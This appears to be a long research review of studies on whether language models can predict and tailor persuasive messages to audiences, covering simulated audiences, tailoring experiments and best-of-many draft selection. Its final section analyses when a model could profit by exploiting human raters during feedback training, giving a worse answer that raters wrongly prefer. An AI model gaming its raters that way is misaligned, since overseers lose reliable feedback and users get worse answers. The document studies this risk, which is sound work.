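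The best models predicted the exact rating 49% of the time for content, 45% for cravings and 49% for quitting. Models without the smoker's earlier ratings were right at most 39% of the time. With the five ratings merged into three (negative, neutral and positive), the best accuracy was between 66% and 75%.

The models may have done well by learning how high each smoker's ratings tend to be, rather than which messages suit which smoker. If one smoker rates almost everything 5 and another rates almost everything 3, a model that has seen seven ratings from each can do well by predicting 5 for the first and 3 for the second, even if it can't predict which message either would prefer. The conventional classifiers in the study couldn't do this because they were given only the smokers' characteristics. A better test would be whether a model beats a formula that always predicts each smoker's own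 most common rating.

The smokers also rated how helpful a message seemed, which poorly predicts whether it works. For AI training, however, the rating itself matters. Knowing that a rater is generous doesn't help a model choose between two answers for that rater.

### Flattened and caricatured audiences

In simulated audiences, people within a group are too similar, and the groups are too different from each other. When Park and colleagues gave Opus only demographic details, the standard deviation of its answers was 70% of that of real answers. The average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.57 in the simulation and 0.26 in reality, so simulated conservatives and liberals kept to their ideology more consistently than real ones. Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found both problems in simulated opinion polls.

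Profiles that included interviews and survey answers reduced both faults but did not remove them. The variation rose to 87% of the real figure, and the correlation with ideology fell to 0.38.

In the study by Peng and colleagues, even the 500 answers didn't make the twins very individual. Twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed by an average of 0.252 from the person's, but by only 0.132 from that of a persona given nothing but demographics. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for political moderates. The twins were more trusting, more comfortable with hiring algorithms, and better informed than the people they represented.

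Caricature can ruin a forecast of a gap without affecting the forecast of the average. Suppose an environmental group signs a leaflet that raises support by 10 points among people who trust the group and does nothing for anyone else:

| | Drivers who trust the group | Non-drivers who trust the group | Effect on drivers | Effect on non-drivers | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 45% | 55% | +4.5 | +5.5 | +5 | 1 |
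| Simulated residents | 10% | 90% | +1 | +9 | +5 | 8 |

The simulation predicts the average effect exactly but makes the gap between audiences eight times too large. A campaign that relied on it would stop sending the leaflet to drivers, even though they respond almost as well as anyone. This could be why a model can rank messages fairly well overall and still predict many audience differences that don't exist.

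Flattening also inflates effects measured in standard deviations. In the simulations with full profiles, the median effect was 4.9 times the human one, and Park and colleagues attribute 37% of the inflation to the smaller spread.

Newer models don't necessarily vary their answers more realistically or exaggerate effects less. Opus predicted individual answers about 4 percentage points more accurately than the older GPT-4o. But when the models were given only demographics, GPT-4o's answers varied 94% as much as real ones, compared with 70% for Opus. When they were given interviews, GPT-4o exaggerated effects by a factor of 3.3, compared with 5.2 for Opus. Training helped more. A mid-sized open model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' profiles and answers removed a median of 69% of the distortions seen with demographic prompts, compared with 53.5% for Opus with full profiles.

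### Missing skill or missing differences

These results could mean that models lack the skill to predict who will respond to a message, or that audiences respond so similarly that there is hardly anything to predict. A better model could improve the predictions only in the first case.

The human data suggest that, for most traits, people in different groups respond similarly to the same message. Differences by gender and ethnicity were significant only slightly more often than expected by chance, and the foreign-policy experiments found no more significant differences than chance would produce. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which unrepresentative samples, such as online workers, often showed similar effects to representative ones.

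But a lack of real differences can't explain why models predict false ones. Researchers can simulate as many people as they like, so a model's forecast of a gap needn't contain much sampling error. If a model forecasts large gaps where the real ones are tiny, it is wrong, however noisy the human data are. Party differences are also a problem for the second reading, because they seem to be real and GPT-4 showed no clear ability to predict them. Both readings are probably partly right, in that most messages don't divide audiences much and models are poor at recognizing the ones that do.

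An experiment could separate the two readings by using messages that are known to divide audiences. Researchers would first test a large pool of messages on people and keep about 40. Most of these would move one audience much more than the other, with some favoring each audience, and the rest would move both equally. The researchers would register the model's forecasts, then measure the gaps between audiences again with new participants, because some of the widest gaps in the first round would be due to chance.

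Suppose the true gaps among these 40 messages have a standard deviation of 4 points, and 2,400 people, split equally between two groups, read each message. If all the messages share a large control group, the chance error that affects the ranking of the gaps is about 2 points, so the reliability is 0.8. A forecaster whose predictions correlate at 0.5 with the true gaps would then show a measured correlation of about 0.45, roughly three times the typical chance error for 40 messages. With ordinary messages, whose gaps might have a standard deviation of 1 point, the measured correlation would be 0.22 and the result would be ambiguous. The experiment needs about 96,000 readers, which is a large sample, but the campaign advertisements in the archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed were shown to more than 500,000 people.

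If a model couldn't predict which audience a divisive message would move more, it would lack the skill being tested. If it could, its poor scores on other messages would probably be due to small differences between audiences. Researchers could check this without a model by measuring how much the gap between audiences varies across a random sample of ordinary messages. They would also need to test the model on divisive messages that don't name a party or politician, since a model could predict that praise from a Republican senator moves Republicans more than Democrats and still be unable to predict which group will respond to an argument about bus fares.

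## How much tailoring messages to audiences has gained in experiments

Models are poor at predicting which audience a message will persuade, so messages they tailor to an audience shouldn't be much more persuasive than untailored ones. Researchers have tested this by writing or choosing messages to fit their recipients and measuring the extra effect. These experiments test forecasting only indirectly. A model writing a leaflet for a 61-year-old retired driver has to guess what will persuade that driver, and a good guess should make the leaflet more persuasive.

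### What to compare a tailored message with

A campaign that knows nothing about its audience can still send everyone its best leaflet. What tailoring gains is the improvement over that leaflet, and an experiment that compares a tailored message with anything weaker will overstate it. In the invented city, the tailored plan sends leaflet B to drivers and leaflet A to non-drivers:

| What residents receive | Effect on drivers | Effect on non-drivers | Average effect | Apparent gain from tailoring |
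|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored: B for drivers, A for non-drivers | +3 | +5 | +4 | |
| No leaflet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mismatched: A for drivers, B for non-drivers | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| B for everyone | +3 | +1 | +2 | 2 |
| A for everyone | +1 | +5 | +3 | 1 |

The apparent gain ranges from 1 to 4 points, even though the leaflets and residents are the same throughout. Only the last row helps the campaign decide. If drivers also responded better to A, tailoring would gain nothing.

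Experiments often compare tailored messages with mismatched ones rather than untailored ones, which counts the damage done by a bad match as a benefit of a good one. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons. They had GPT-4 write messages as a Democrat, as a Republican or with no role, and showed them to 4,955 Americans. Messages against vaccine mandates moved readers 3.7 points further when the role matched the reader's party than when it clashed, but the matched messages did no better than those written with no role. For messages claiming that American elections are rigged, matched messages moved readers 4.3 points further than mismatched ones and 2.6 points further than those written with no role, though the 2.6-point difference is not statistically significant after correcting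 for the number of tests.

Averaged over three issues, the matched messages had no clear advantage over either alternative. This may be partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing as a partisan. Readers correctly identified its party only 46% of the time.

### Targeting from measured effects

A campaign can also tailor its messages without a language model's predictions. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which Tappin and colleagues tested messages on people, then used machine learning to work out which messages persuaded which demographic groups. Targeting messages this way had an advantage on one policy issue but not on another, and using more traits to choose the message brought no further gain.

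Tappin and colleagues had measurements of how groups respond, which a model's forecasts would replace. If tailoring based on measurements gains little on an issue, the audiences probably respond too similarly for tailoring based on forecasts to gain much with the same messages. Sampling error must also have reduced their gains, because it makes the wrong message look best for some groups. A model could still do better by writing new messages that divide the audience more, and most later experiments had models try this.

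### Messages written for known traits

In an early test, Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and had it write messages to them about prominent political issues. The messages were persuasive, but not significantly more so than messages written without those details, according to *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024).

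Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the participant's survey answers, a six-turn conversation, or a six-turn "motivational interview", which encourages people to find their own reasons to change. The researchers had predicted that the effects would increase in that order.

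In the experiments, attitudes moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The generic message did about as well as the tailored one and the conversation, and the interview was often the weakest. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so a 1-point gain from tailoring would probably have gone unnoticed, although it would be a quarter or more of the whole effect.

One possible reason for the result is that GPT-4 apparently tailored its wording more than its arguments. When Argyle and colleagues mapped the messages by similarity, the tailored and generic ones formed separate clusters, but the clusters overlapped when they mapped one-sentence summaries of the arguments. They wanted the arguments to stay similar, because differences in argument would have confounded the comparison. But leaflets A and B make different arguments (children's lungs or cheaper buses), and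 a model that chose a different argument for each person might gain more than one that rephrased the same argument.

### Matching personality, and a test with real money

Tests of matching messages to personality have had more favourable results. Salvi and colleagues cite a study by Simchon and colleagues in which ChatGPT rephrased political advertisements to suit different personalities, and the tailored versions were slightly more persuasive than generic ones. They also cite Matz and colleagues, who reported clearer gains from matching messages to personality and moral values.

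Many of the comparisons by Matz and colleagues were between messages written for different kinds of people, such as an iPhone advertisement for extraverts and one for introverts, so they measured the gain over a mismatched message. The final study used a stricter test, comparing a generic advertisement with ones ChatGPT wrote for each of 297 people based on that person's most unusual trait. The purchases were hypothetical. People whose first advertisement for a weekend in Rome was tailored to them said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people whose first one was generic. The difference for a pair of sneakers could have been due to chance.

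In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), each participant could keep a real 10-cent bonus or give some of it to six cancer charities. Each charity was advertised by a short social media post. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote the posts in three versions: generic, tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and "falsely personalized", or tailored to someone unlike the reader. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might see a post written for a young, secular, left-wing woman.

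In the first experiment, with 658 people, falsely personalized posts raised less money than generic ones, but correctly tailored posts did not raise more. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts did raise more than generic ones. The human writers had changed in between, from people with training in behavioural science to laypeople who wrote for their own demographic group and earned more if their posts raised more. GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money than the human ones in both experiments. The results for falsely personalized posts show that readers respond to whom a post seems to be for. However, avoiding a bad match is easier than finding a good one, and a generic post already avoids a bad match.

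### Debates with and without personal data

The most widely cited evidence for tailoring comes from Salvi and colleagues, who had 820 Americans debate a live opponent online for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

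Participants who debated GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards if GPT-4 had their personal data, compared with participants who debated a human without the data. That figure combines the effect of debating GPT-4 with the effect of tailoring. Without the data, the odds were still 21.3% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, though this difference could have been chance. Giving the data to human debaters didn't help them.

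The gain from tailoring is the ratio of GPT-4's two results, 1.817 ÷ 1.213, or about 1.5. If a human opponent would bring a participant closer half of the time, GPT-4 would do so about 55% of the time without personal data and 64% with it. This would be a large gain, but the estimate is very uncertain because each condition had only 150 debates. Calculated roughly from the published intervals, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 (no gain) to 2.2.

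Other researchers have misread the headline figure. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the published version's figure of 81.2% as the advantage over "a persuader operating without personalization data", and describes a consensus that personalization is decisive. In its own experiment, every group received tailored messages except the control group, which read a neutral text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of any argument.

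The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, doesn't help measure the gain from tailoring either, because only one of its seven studies, the debate study by Salvi and colleagues, tailored the messages.

### The largest test

The best estimate comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 positions on political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

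The researchers tried three ways of tailoring:

1. They put the participant's initial rating, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
2. They trained models on earlier conversations that came with this information plus nine demographic and political facts.
3. They gave all of this information to a second model, trained on measured changes of opinion, which picked the reply it expected to persuade that person most.

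Across all three, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, which is an improvement of about 5%. No single method in any of the experiments added more than 1 point. Other changes did much more:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the participant, all methods | 0.4 |
| A model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
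| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, with GPT-4o | 2.9 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, with GPT-4.5 | 3.6 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from how OpenAI trained them after the text-prediction stage.

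An average gain of 0.43 points is real and could matter to a campaign that talks to millions of people, since adding a few facts to a prompt costs almost nothing. It also fits the null results, because the experiments of Argyle and colleagues would have needed roughly 12 to 22 times as many participants to detect a gain that small.

Hackenburg and colleagues take the result as support for theories that people differ only a little in how they respond to political messages. It could also be that the models had useful information but lacked the skill to use it. The third method makes this less likely, because the model that picked the replies was trained on measured changes of opinion and didn't depend on a prompted model's assumptions about, say, older conservatives, yet it still gained less than a point. However, it could only choose among replies that the first model had written, and those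 may not have differed in ways that suited different people.

### Why the results disagree

Estimates of the gain from tailoring differ partly because experiments compare tailored messages with different alternatives. The largest estimates come from experiments that compare tailored messages with mismatched ones, or a human with a model that tailors its messages.

Tailoring seems to improve how people rate a message more reliably than it changes what they think or do. In one experiment by Matz and colleagues, 320 people each saw only one version of an advertisement and one version of a political speech. People rated matched versions higher, but the effects on what they would pay or donate were small enough to be chance. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes similar results in recent studies of chatbots that ask for donations, where changing the chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality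 altered trust and empathy but did not consistently alter donations. These findings make tailoring look less useful to a campaign, but they are less reassuring about model training, which rewards messages that raters score highly.

A conversation also reveals much of what a profile would. Someone who objects to the driving charge because the buses stop at nine will probably say so, and the model can answer that objection without knowing the person's age or party. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had GPT-5.2 rate chatbots from 1 to 5 on how directly they responded to a participant's own points. Averages were between 3.6 and 4.2 for every model and prompt, even though the experiment wasn't about personalization. The "generic" condition in a conversation is therefore already partly tailored, so a profile can add less.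 The debates organized by Salvi and colleagues may be a partial exception, because each side had to make its opening case before it could respond to the other's.

It is less clear how much the gain depends on which traits the model is given. Tailoring to personality has done better than tailoring to demographics, but mostly in studies that measured ratings or stated intentions, so the advantage could come from the type of trait or the type of outcome. The *Science* study gave models people's own reasons for their opinion on the issue, which are more relevant than either kind of trait, and the gain was still under a point. Argyle and colleagues suggest that some background information that is harder to obtain might help more, but nobody has yet shown which information that is.

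Small studies tend to exaggerate the gains they find. With 150 debates per condition, only a large difference will be statistically significant, so a clear gain in a small study is often partly due to chance. The *Science* study should therefore get more weight than the others. Its estimate of about half a point applies to political conversations in Britain with models from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model might use the same information better.

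### Where larger gains have come from

Telling models to rely on facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies in the *Science* study. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, one of the better-known theories of how to tailor a political message, recasts an argument in terms of the audience's own values. It did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

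The most persuasive strategies produced the most checkable claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims did not have to be true. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. But falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive.

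In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with skilled human persuaders. The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, received pay for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. The models used the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study. All effects are relative to a chat about something unrelated to politics:

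| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, coached on how the AI had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limit doesn't isolate the effect of information, because a shorter reply also has less room for warmth and rebuttal. But the result suggests that the AI was no better than a good debater at reading the person it was talking to.

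Hackenburg and colleagues also divided the participants into 49 groups based on 14 characteristics, and the AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of the groups. Only two characteristics clearly changed the size of this lead. It was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position, perhaps partly because they could move further towards it, and somewhat larger among those who knew less about the issue. In a separate test with real donations to Save the Children, the AI raised about three times as much as professional canvassers.

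If raters respond like these participants, a model rewarded for approval could gain more by filling its answers with plausible claims, which persuade almost everyone, than by working out who is rating it.

Chen and colleagues, however, found no overall benefit from the same information instruction when they tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so. GPT-5 raised the share of people who took its side by 20 percentage points with the plain instruction and by 11 with the information instruction. Persuasiveness also varied by model. In the second of their two experiments, the average effect ranged from 12 points for Grok 4 to 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both differences are many times larger than the gain from tailoring in the *Science* study, although the scales aren't directly comparable, because a small change of opinion can move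 someone from opposition to support.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the strategies that went with larger changes of opinion, using GPT-5.2's ratings of 4,790 conversations:

| Strategy | Change in attitude (five-point scale) for each extra point of rating |
|---|---|
| Urging the person to act, for example by signing a petition | +0.38 |
| Asking about the person's situation | +0.09 |
| Responding to the person's own points | +0.08 |
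| Citing sources and numbers | +0.01 |
| Rebutting and challenging the person | −0.33 |

Asking people about themselves and responding to what they say were each associated with slightly more persuasion, but this may not show that tailoring works, because nobody randomly assigned these strategies and the chatbots adapted to how the conversation was going. In one published transcript, the chatbot says it is glad that they agree, and only then urges the participant to contact a representative. Chatbots may make calls to action to people they have already persuaded, just as they rebut people who are resisting. People who are open to persuasion may also reveal more about themselves, giving the chatbot more to respond to.

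## What a forecast is worth when choosing among many drafts

A campaign can profit from forecasts without tailoring anything. It can have a model write many drafts of the same leaflet, forecast the effect of each, and print the draft with the highest forecast. Compared with printing a random draft, the average gain is

gain = r × s × m(N)

where N is the number of drafts, s is the standard deviation of their true effects, and r is the correlation between the forecasts and the true effects. The last term, m(N), is the expected largest of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for it, which comes to 0.56 for 2 drafts, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

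The highest of ten forecasts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the average forecast. The true effect of that draft is on average r times 1.54 standard deviations above the average effect, where r is the correlation between forecasts and true effects, which is 1 if the forecasts are perfect. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive an equivalent result and equate it with the breeder's equation, which predicts how much a trait improves when breeders select the best animals.

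If the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and the forecaster has an r of 0.4, a little below GPT-4's score in survey megastudies, choosing among 10 drafts gains 0.4 × 1 × 1.54, or about 0.6 points. Choosing among 100 gains about 1.0, and choosing among 1,000 adds only another 0.3. Improving the forecaster's accuracy helps more than adding drafts, since a forecaster with an r of 0.8 gains as much from 10 drafts as one with an r of 0.4 gains from nearly 600.

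The formula assumes that forecasts and effects are normally distributed, that the drafts are independent draws from the same pool, and that r is the correlation with true effects rather than noisy measurements. It also assumes that r is the correlation within the pool of drafts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how much this last assumption matters, though it studies the quality of chatbot answers rather than persuasion. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts got good answers.

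By the formula, a forecaster captures a share r of the gain that perfect choices would bring. GPT-5 captured 21%, much closer to 27% than to 47%. Ties probably explain some of the remaining shortfall, since GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking it directly which answer was better raised the share captured from 21% to 61%, although 500 of the pairs were deliberately easy. Asking a model to rate each leaflet from 0 to 100 may therefore be a poor way to pick the best of several.

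### The stronger message or the better match

The same formula shows why matching messages to audiences adds so little. Suppose the standard deviation across the city's drafts is 1 point for the average effect, as before, and also 1 point for the gap between drivers and non-drivers. The effect on each audience differs from a draft's average effect by half the gap, so s is 0.5 for the audience-specific part. Suppose also that r is 0.4 for average effects and 0.2 (close to GPT-4's corrected score for gender) for the audience-specific part.

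| How the campaign chooses | Gain from 10 drafts | Gain from 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| One draft for everyone, using forecasts of the average effect | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| One draft per audience, using only forecasts of the audience-specific part | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| One draft per audience, using both forecasts | 0.63 | 1.03 |

Using both forecasts gains hardly more than ignoring the audience. The gains don't add up, because the draft that looks strongest overall is seldom the one that looks like the best match, and the campaign can print only one of them for each audience. If the two parts are independent, the gain from using both is

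gain = m(N) × √((0.4 × 1)² + (0.2 × 0.5)²)

and squaring makes the smaller term almost disappear. Raising r for the audience-specific part to 0.4, about GPT-4's corrected score for party, would increase the benefit of matching from 0.02 to 0.07 points with 10 drafts.

Even a forecaster that perfectly predicted both a draft's overall effect and how that effect varies by audience would gain only 1.72 points from 10 drafts by matching drafts to audiences. That is 12% more than the 1.54 points it would gain by sending everyone the strongest draft. Tailoring gained a whole point with leaflets A and B, but they are unusual because they differ more in whom they move than in how much they move people overall.

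### How much real messages differ

Hewitt and colleagues analysed an archive of campaign ads that gives a realistic value of s. It covers 146 experiments by 51 campaigns, all supporting Democrats or opposing Republicans. The spreads given earlier compare ads from different experiments, but a campaign chooses among its own ads, so the relevant spread is the one within an experiment, which is slightly smaller. The gains below assume an r of 0.4.

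| Races | Average effect, in points | Spread within an experiment (95% interval) | Gain from 10 ads | Gain from 100 ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.3 (0.8 to 1.8) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.4 (0 to 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Choosing among ten ads by forecast would make the campaign's advertising about a fifth to a third more persuasive. The middle row is the least certain because the data are compatible with no differences between ads in the same experiment.

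Hewitt and colleagues also simulated what a Senate campaign would gain by testing its ads on people. They assumed advertising costs $200 per vote gained, an ad costs $15,000 to make, and each test participant costs $2.50. The best plan was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on testing. A campaign with $1 million would then gain 1,581 votes on top of the 5,000 it would have won without testing, and one with $5 million would gain 15,197 on top of 25,000.

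On the same assumptions, the $1 million campaign would gain roughly 700 votes by using a forecaster with an r of 0.4 to pick from five finished ads without any testing. That is about half the gain from testing, and most of the cost would be making the extra ads. Written drafts cost almost nothing to make, so a forecaster is more useful for leaflets than for television ads.

These vote totals depend on the assumption that differences between ads shrink in the field by the same proportion as the average effect. The researchers could not check this. The *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives a factor of about 100 for the shrinkage from survey to field effects in the 2020 races below the presidency.

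Theories of persuasion can't easily replace a model, because they predicted so little about these ads. Hewitt and colleagues made 39 comparisons of an ad feature across elections, and only one gave a consistent and significant result. Pushier ads raised a candidate's favorability more in both sets of 2020 races, but the pattern did not hold for vote choice.

Together, the main theories explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election (39% is the corrected figure). Explaining 39% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62, which would be excellent for a forecast. But the researchers calculated that figure after the results were in, using the weights that best fitted that election's ads. A campaign would need the weights beforehand, and weights from one election predicted effects in the next poorly. A language model could do better if it can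 identify which features suit the current race.

### Drafts written by models

Machine-written messages may vary more than campaign ads. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues, an average of three per model per issue. Some of the 25,982 people in their experiment each read one of these messages. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points.

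After allowing for model size and sampling error, the researchers estimated a standard deviation of 3.4 points between messages, 1.0 between models and 2.3 between issues. The choice of draft therefore mattered considerably more than the choice between similarly sized models. With an s of 3.4 and an r of 0.4, choosing among 10 drafts would gain 2.1 points and choosing among 100 would gain 3.4.

Those gains are probably too high for a strong model choosing among its own drafts. Some of the 24 models were small and wrote messages that were incoherent, off topic or on the wrong side. The only feature of the messages that reliably predicted persuasion was whether the model had completed the task. A few broken drafts in the pool make s large and are easy to spot, but a current model rarely writes one. The estimate of 3.4 may also include differences in how well each model handled each issue, which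 wouldn't exist among one model's drafts on one issue.

### Selection in practice

In the 2024 preprint of the *Nature* study, GPT-4 ranked existing vaccine-related posts by how harmful it expected them to be. The five it ranked as most harmful had lowered people's vaccination intentions by 2.77 percentage points. Someone could use the same ranking to decide which existing posts to spread, without having GPT-4 write anything.

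The 2.77-point drop is the effect of those five posts, while the gain from choosing them is the difference between that effect and the effect of the average post in the set. The gain is less than 2.77 points if the average post also lowered intentions. Chance errors in measuring the posts' effects shouldn't have inflated the 2.77 figure, provided that GPT-4 ranked the posts by its own forecasts and did not remember the results.

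Hackenburg and colleagues tested selection during live conversations in the *Science* study. They trained a version of GPT-4o on the outcomes of 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. For each reply, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidates, and this model picked the one it predicted would persuade the most.

With two open models, selection added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3, an increase of nearly a third. Selection made the smaller model, which has 8 billion weights, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller with models that companies had already trained extensively. Selection changed their effect by −0.1 points in one experiment and by 0.8 in another that used 20 candidates. The average gain was 0.6 points, compared with an effect of 9.8 without selection.

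Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' models gave more consistent replies, which left the scorer less to choose from and would mean a smaller s in the formula. The scorer may also have been less accurate on those replies, which would mean a smaller r, and the results can't separate the two effects. Even with the open models, each choice added only about 0.33 points, if the gains from about seven replies simply added up. That implies r × s was about 0.2 points per reply. The scorer chose only among replies written under the same persuasion strategy, and the researchers expect larger gains from choosing across strategies.

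Selection also reduced the open models' share of accurate claims by 2 percentage points and led them to make about one more checkable claim per conversation. At 0.3 points of persuasion per claim, the extra claims would account for only about a seventh of the gain in persuasion.

### Why the top forecast is overrated

The draft with the highest forecast usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its forecast is much too high. This overestimate tends to grow with the number of drafts. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

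Suppose that, in the example with an r of 0.4 and an s of 1 point, each forecast is the true effect plus an independent error. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of 2.5 points (1 ÷ 0.4), so they vary much more than the true effects do.

| Drafts | Forecast advantage of the top draft over the average draft | True advantage | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
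| 1,000 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

Going from 10 drafts to 100 makes the top-ranked draft 0.4 points more persuasive and increases the forecast's exaggeration by 2.1 points. The campaign still gains by choosing the top-ranked draft over a random one. But if tests have shown that its current leaflet is 1.5 points better than the average draft, replacing it with the top-ranked draft out of 100 would lose half a point on average, even though the forecast gain is large. Multiplying all forecast advantages by r², here 0.16, corrects their size on average but doesn't change the ranking.

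Hu and Tang measured the same effect when language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. A program scored four rewrites on a small set of questions and picked the best. With 16 questions, the winner's advantage on new questions was only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. The theory's predictions of this percentage were off by an average of 6 percentage points assuming normal distributions, and 3 points using the actual distribution, which included a few disastrous rewrites.

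Averaging over many prompts, as noted earlier, removes only the errors that they don't share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the share of the error variance that remains after averaging k judgments whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another:

remaining share = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging the forecasts from 25 prompts would raise r from 0.4 to 0.91 if their errors were independent, but only to 0.52 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.42 if the correlation were 0.9. Prompts to the same model probably share much of their error, because the same training shapes every answer. Different models also share errors, as the test on Reddit arguments showed.

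A shared error does harm only when it favors some drafts over others, because an error that is the same for every draft leaves their order unchanged. Suppose a model overrates leaflets written as a child's letter by 3 points, whatever the prompt, while its other forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 point. If one draft in twenty takes that form, a set of 10 drafts has a 40% chance of including at least one, and a set of 100 has a 99% chance. With 100 drafts, the campaign will nearly always print a child's letter, even if such letters persuade no better than other drafts.

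Repeated rounds make this worse. If a campaign has the model rewrite the winning leaflet, forecasts how the new versions will do and picks again, each round can add more of whatever the forecaster overrates. In Hu and Tang's main study, programs that reused the same 16 questions ended with instructions that scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on new ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

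The best protection is to use the model to pick the finalists, then test them on people to pick the winner. With an r of 0.4 and an s of 1 point, the ten drafts with the highest forecasts out of 100 are on average about 0.7 points better than the average draft. Their true effects still vary almost as much as those of random drafts, so a large enough experiment on those ten would find one about 2.1 points better than the average draft. Testing ten random drafts would gain 1.5 points, and choosing the draft with the highest forecast without testing would gain 1.0.

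## Whether the forecasts are sharp enough to exploit human raters

During feedback training, raters constantly compare a model's answers, which gives it the kind of testing on people that a campaign has to pay for. To exploit the raters through forecasts, the model would have to predict which of two answers they will prefer, and especially when they will prefer the worse one.

Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure this. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers and picks the better answer in 70 of them:

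| Forecaster | Correct when the rater picks the better answer (70 pairs) | Correct when the rater picks the worse answer (30 pairs) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the better answer | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Tries to spot the rater's errors | 50 | 15 | 65% |

The more accurate forecaster could never be used to exploit a rater. The other correctly predicts 15 of the rater's errors, half of the total, but also predicts 20 that don't happen. If a model gave the worse answer in all 35 of those cases, it would win 15, compared with 20 if it gave the better answer. For a model that can give either answer, exploitation helps only where the rater is more likely than not to be wrong. A model that can't find the right answer can benefit even where the rater is less likely to be wrong, because it gives up nothing by making a wrong answer look good.

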